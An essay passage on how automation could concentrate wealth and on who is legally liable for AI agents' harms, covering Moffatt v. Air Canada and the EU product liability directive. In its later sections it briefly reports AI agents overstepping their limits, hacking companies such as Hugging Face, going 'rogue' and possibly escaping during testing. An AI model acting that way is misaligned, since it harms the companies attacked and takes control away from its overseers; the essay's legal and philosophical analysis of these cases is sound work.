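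Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* argues that the Luddites objected to who controlled the technology and who took the wealth it produced, rather than fearing the machines themselves. This account fits the Nottinghamshire stocking knitters better than the Lancashire crowds.

### Whether wealth would become more concentrated

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that he was probably wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated future. Capital and labour used to complement each other. As hammers became more plentiful relative to workers, for example, each hammer was worth less and each worker's labour was worth more. When the rich accumulated capital, they therefore lowered their own returns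 and raised other people's wages. Machines that work without people would remove this limit on inequality.

A simple calculation illustrates the effect. If a family earns a return *r* on its wealth and reinvests a share *s* of its earnings, its wealth after *t* years is:

*W*(*t*) = *W*(0) × (1 + *s* × *r*)^*t*

Suppose one family starts with £1 million and reinvests 80 per cent of its earnings, while another starts with £100,000 and reinvests 20 per cent. If the return stays at 10 per cent, the richer family would be about 174 times as rich as the other after 50 years, up from 10 times at the start. At a return of 3 per cent, it would be only about 24 times as rich. The poorer family could also save from its wages, but full automation might leave it with little to save.

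Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview with Trammell, adds that inheritance would matter much more and that poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Cheap labour has helped many poor countries attract industry, but it would be of little use if machines were cheaper still.

Wider share ownership is an obvious remedy, but betterthanrandom notes in *Let them eat Nvidia chips* that AI investments are increasingly in private companies that ordinary people cannot buy into. This objection is only partly right, because anyone with a broad pension fund probably already owns a little of the largest chip and cloud companies. People without savings own no shares, whether the companies are public or private.

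In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) questions whether labour's share of income will fall to zero and whether a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He separates issues that he found hard to keep apart in the essay, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment loses value and who really pays a tax. Loss of value could matter a great deal for AI. If a computer earns 40 per cent of its price in a year but loses 35 per cent of its value because better ones appear, its owner's return is 5 per cent.

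Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises two further objections from the technology writer Ben Thompson. He points out that people found other valuable work after machines took over most farming, but Trammell and Patel are discussing machines that could do the other work too. His better objection is that AI able to do everything is hard to reconcile with unchanged property laws. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* similarly complains that people on both sides of such debates often leave key assumptions unstated.

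One of those assumptions is that owners will still command their machines. A shareholder's claim to the income from a data centre depends on courts enforcing it, on voters not changing the law that protects it, and on the machines continuing to work for their owner. An owner who lost command of the machines could also lose the income from them.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". His argument, in outline, is:

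- People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control how it will behave.
- The makers and users of a machine that learns from experience cannot know or control its behaviour well enough.
- When such a machine causes harm, there may therefore be nobody who is responsible for it.

He did not think that giving up learning machines was a realistic solution. His claim about prediction is partly right, but it is doubtful that people are responsible only for what they can predict. A driver who shuts his eyes for ten seconds cannot predict what he will hit, and that is why he is to blame. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, compares an AI agent to a dog, whose owner cannot escape responsibility for a bite by saying that the dog "went rogue".

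The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that a computer system's behaviour is never independent of human intentions, because designers build some of their intentions into the system and users add their own. In a 2015 article, she argued that the technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable, because people decide whether to use machines they cannot understand and who must answer for them.

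Johnson is right that nobody has to release an agent they cannot control. Her reply works less well when many people each contribute a little. Suppose a developer trains a model carefully, another company gives it sensible tools, an employee gives it a reasonable instruction, and the combination still causes harm that none of them could have expected. They all had a part in what the agent did, but it may be unfair to blame any of them. A court can still decide who should pay, because a company can be legally liable for damage even if nobody there deserves blame.

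### Who answers for the machine in law

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the best-known decision about a chatbot, the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia ruled against a company that tried to disclaim responsibility for its own software. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's staff later said this was not possible.

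In a passage quoted by Low (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the website. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, he found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded damages of $650.88.

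Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The precedent is modest because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the chatbot was probably much simpler than today's agents. Rivers's reasoning about the website would apply equally to a language model, but a negligence claim is harder to win if even a careful company could not have foreseen the fault.

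The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) largely avoids this difficulty, because an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale.

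A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates that are within its control. A developer that still controls its system therefore cannot escape liability just because the system learned the dangerous behaviour later.

The directive also makes it easier to win a case about a system nobody fully understands. Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, they only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

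One defence comes close to turning Matthias's gap into law. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer might argue that nobody could have discovered a fault its system had learned. A claimant could answer that by 2026 everyone in the industry knew agents sometimes overstep their limits, so the lack of good safeguards was itself a discoverable defect. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, thinks American jurors may reason in much the same way.

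Under the directive, if a company builds a defective model into its own product, both the company and the model's developer can be liable for all of the damage. They cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In such a case, that term might affect how the two businesses divide the cost, but the injured person would still have a claim against both.

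The directive would not have covered most of the harm that agents did in 2026. It entitles individuals to compensation for injury, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data. Hugging Face and PocketOS could not claim under it because they are companies. Moffatt could not have used it either, because the chatbot's mistake caused only financial loss. A manufacturer also has a defence if it has not put the product on the market or into service, which could protect a developer whose model escapes during testing.

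In the United States, California's case against OpenAI relies on much more general law. The state says that the company's practices are a public nuisance and break the law on unfair competition, and it wants OpenAI to surrender the resulting profits. OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This objection does not answer the charge that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, though it may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant. A nonprofit has filed a separate suit over the July attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

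Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat agents as independent actors. In October two senators announced a bill that would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when agents hack something.

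An agent could not pay compensation itself, because it owns nothing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may one day effectively own themselves. Someone harmed by such a system would have no owner to sue, unless legislators had already decided who would be liable.
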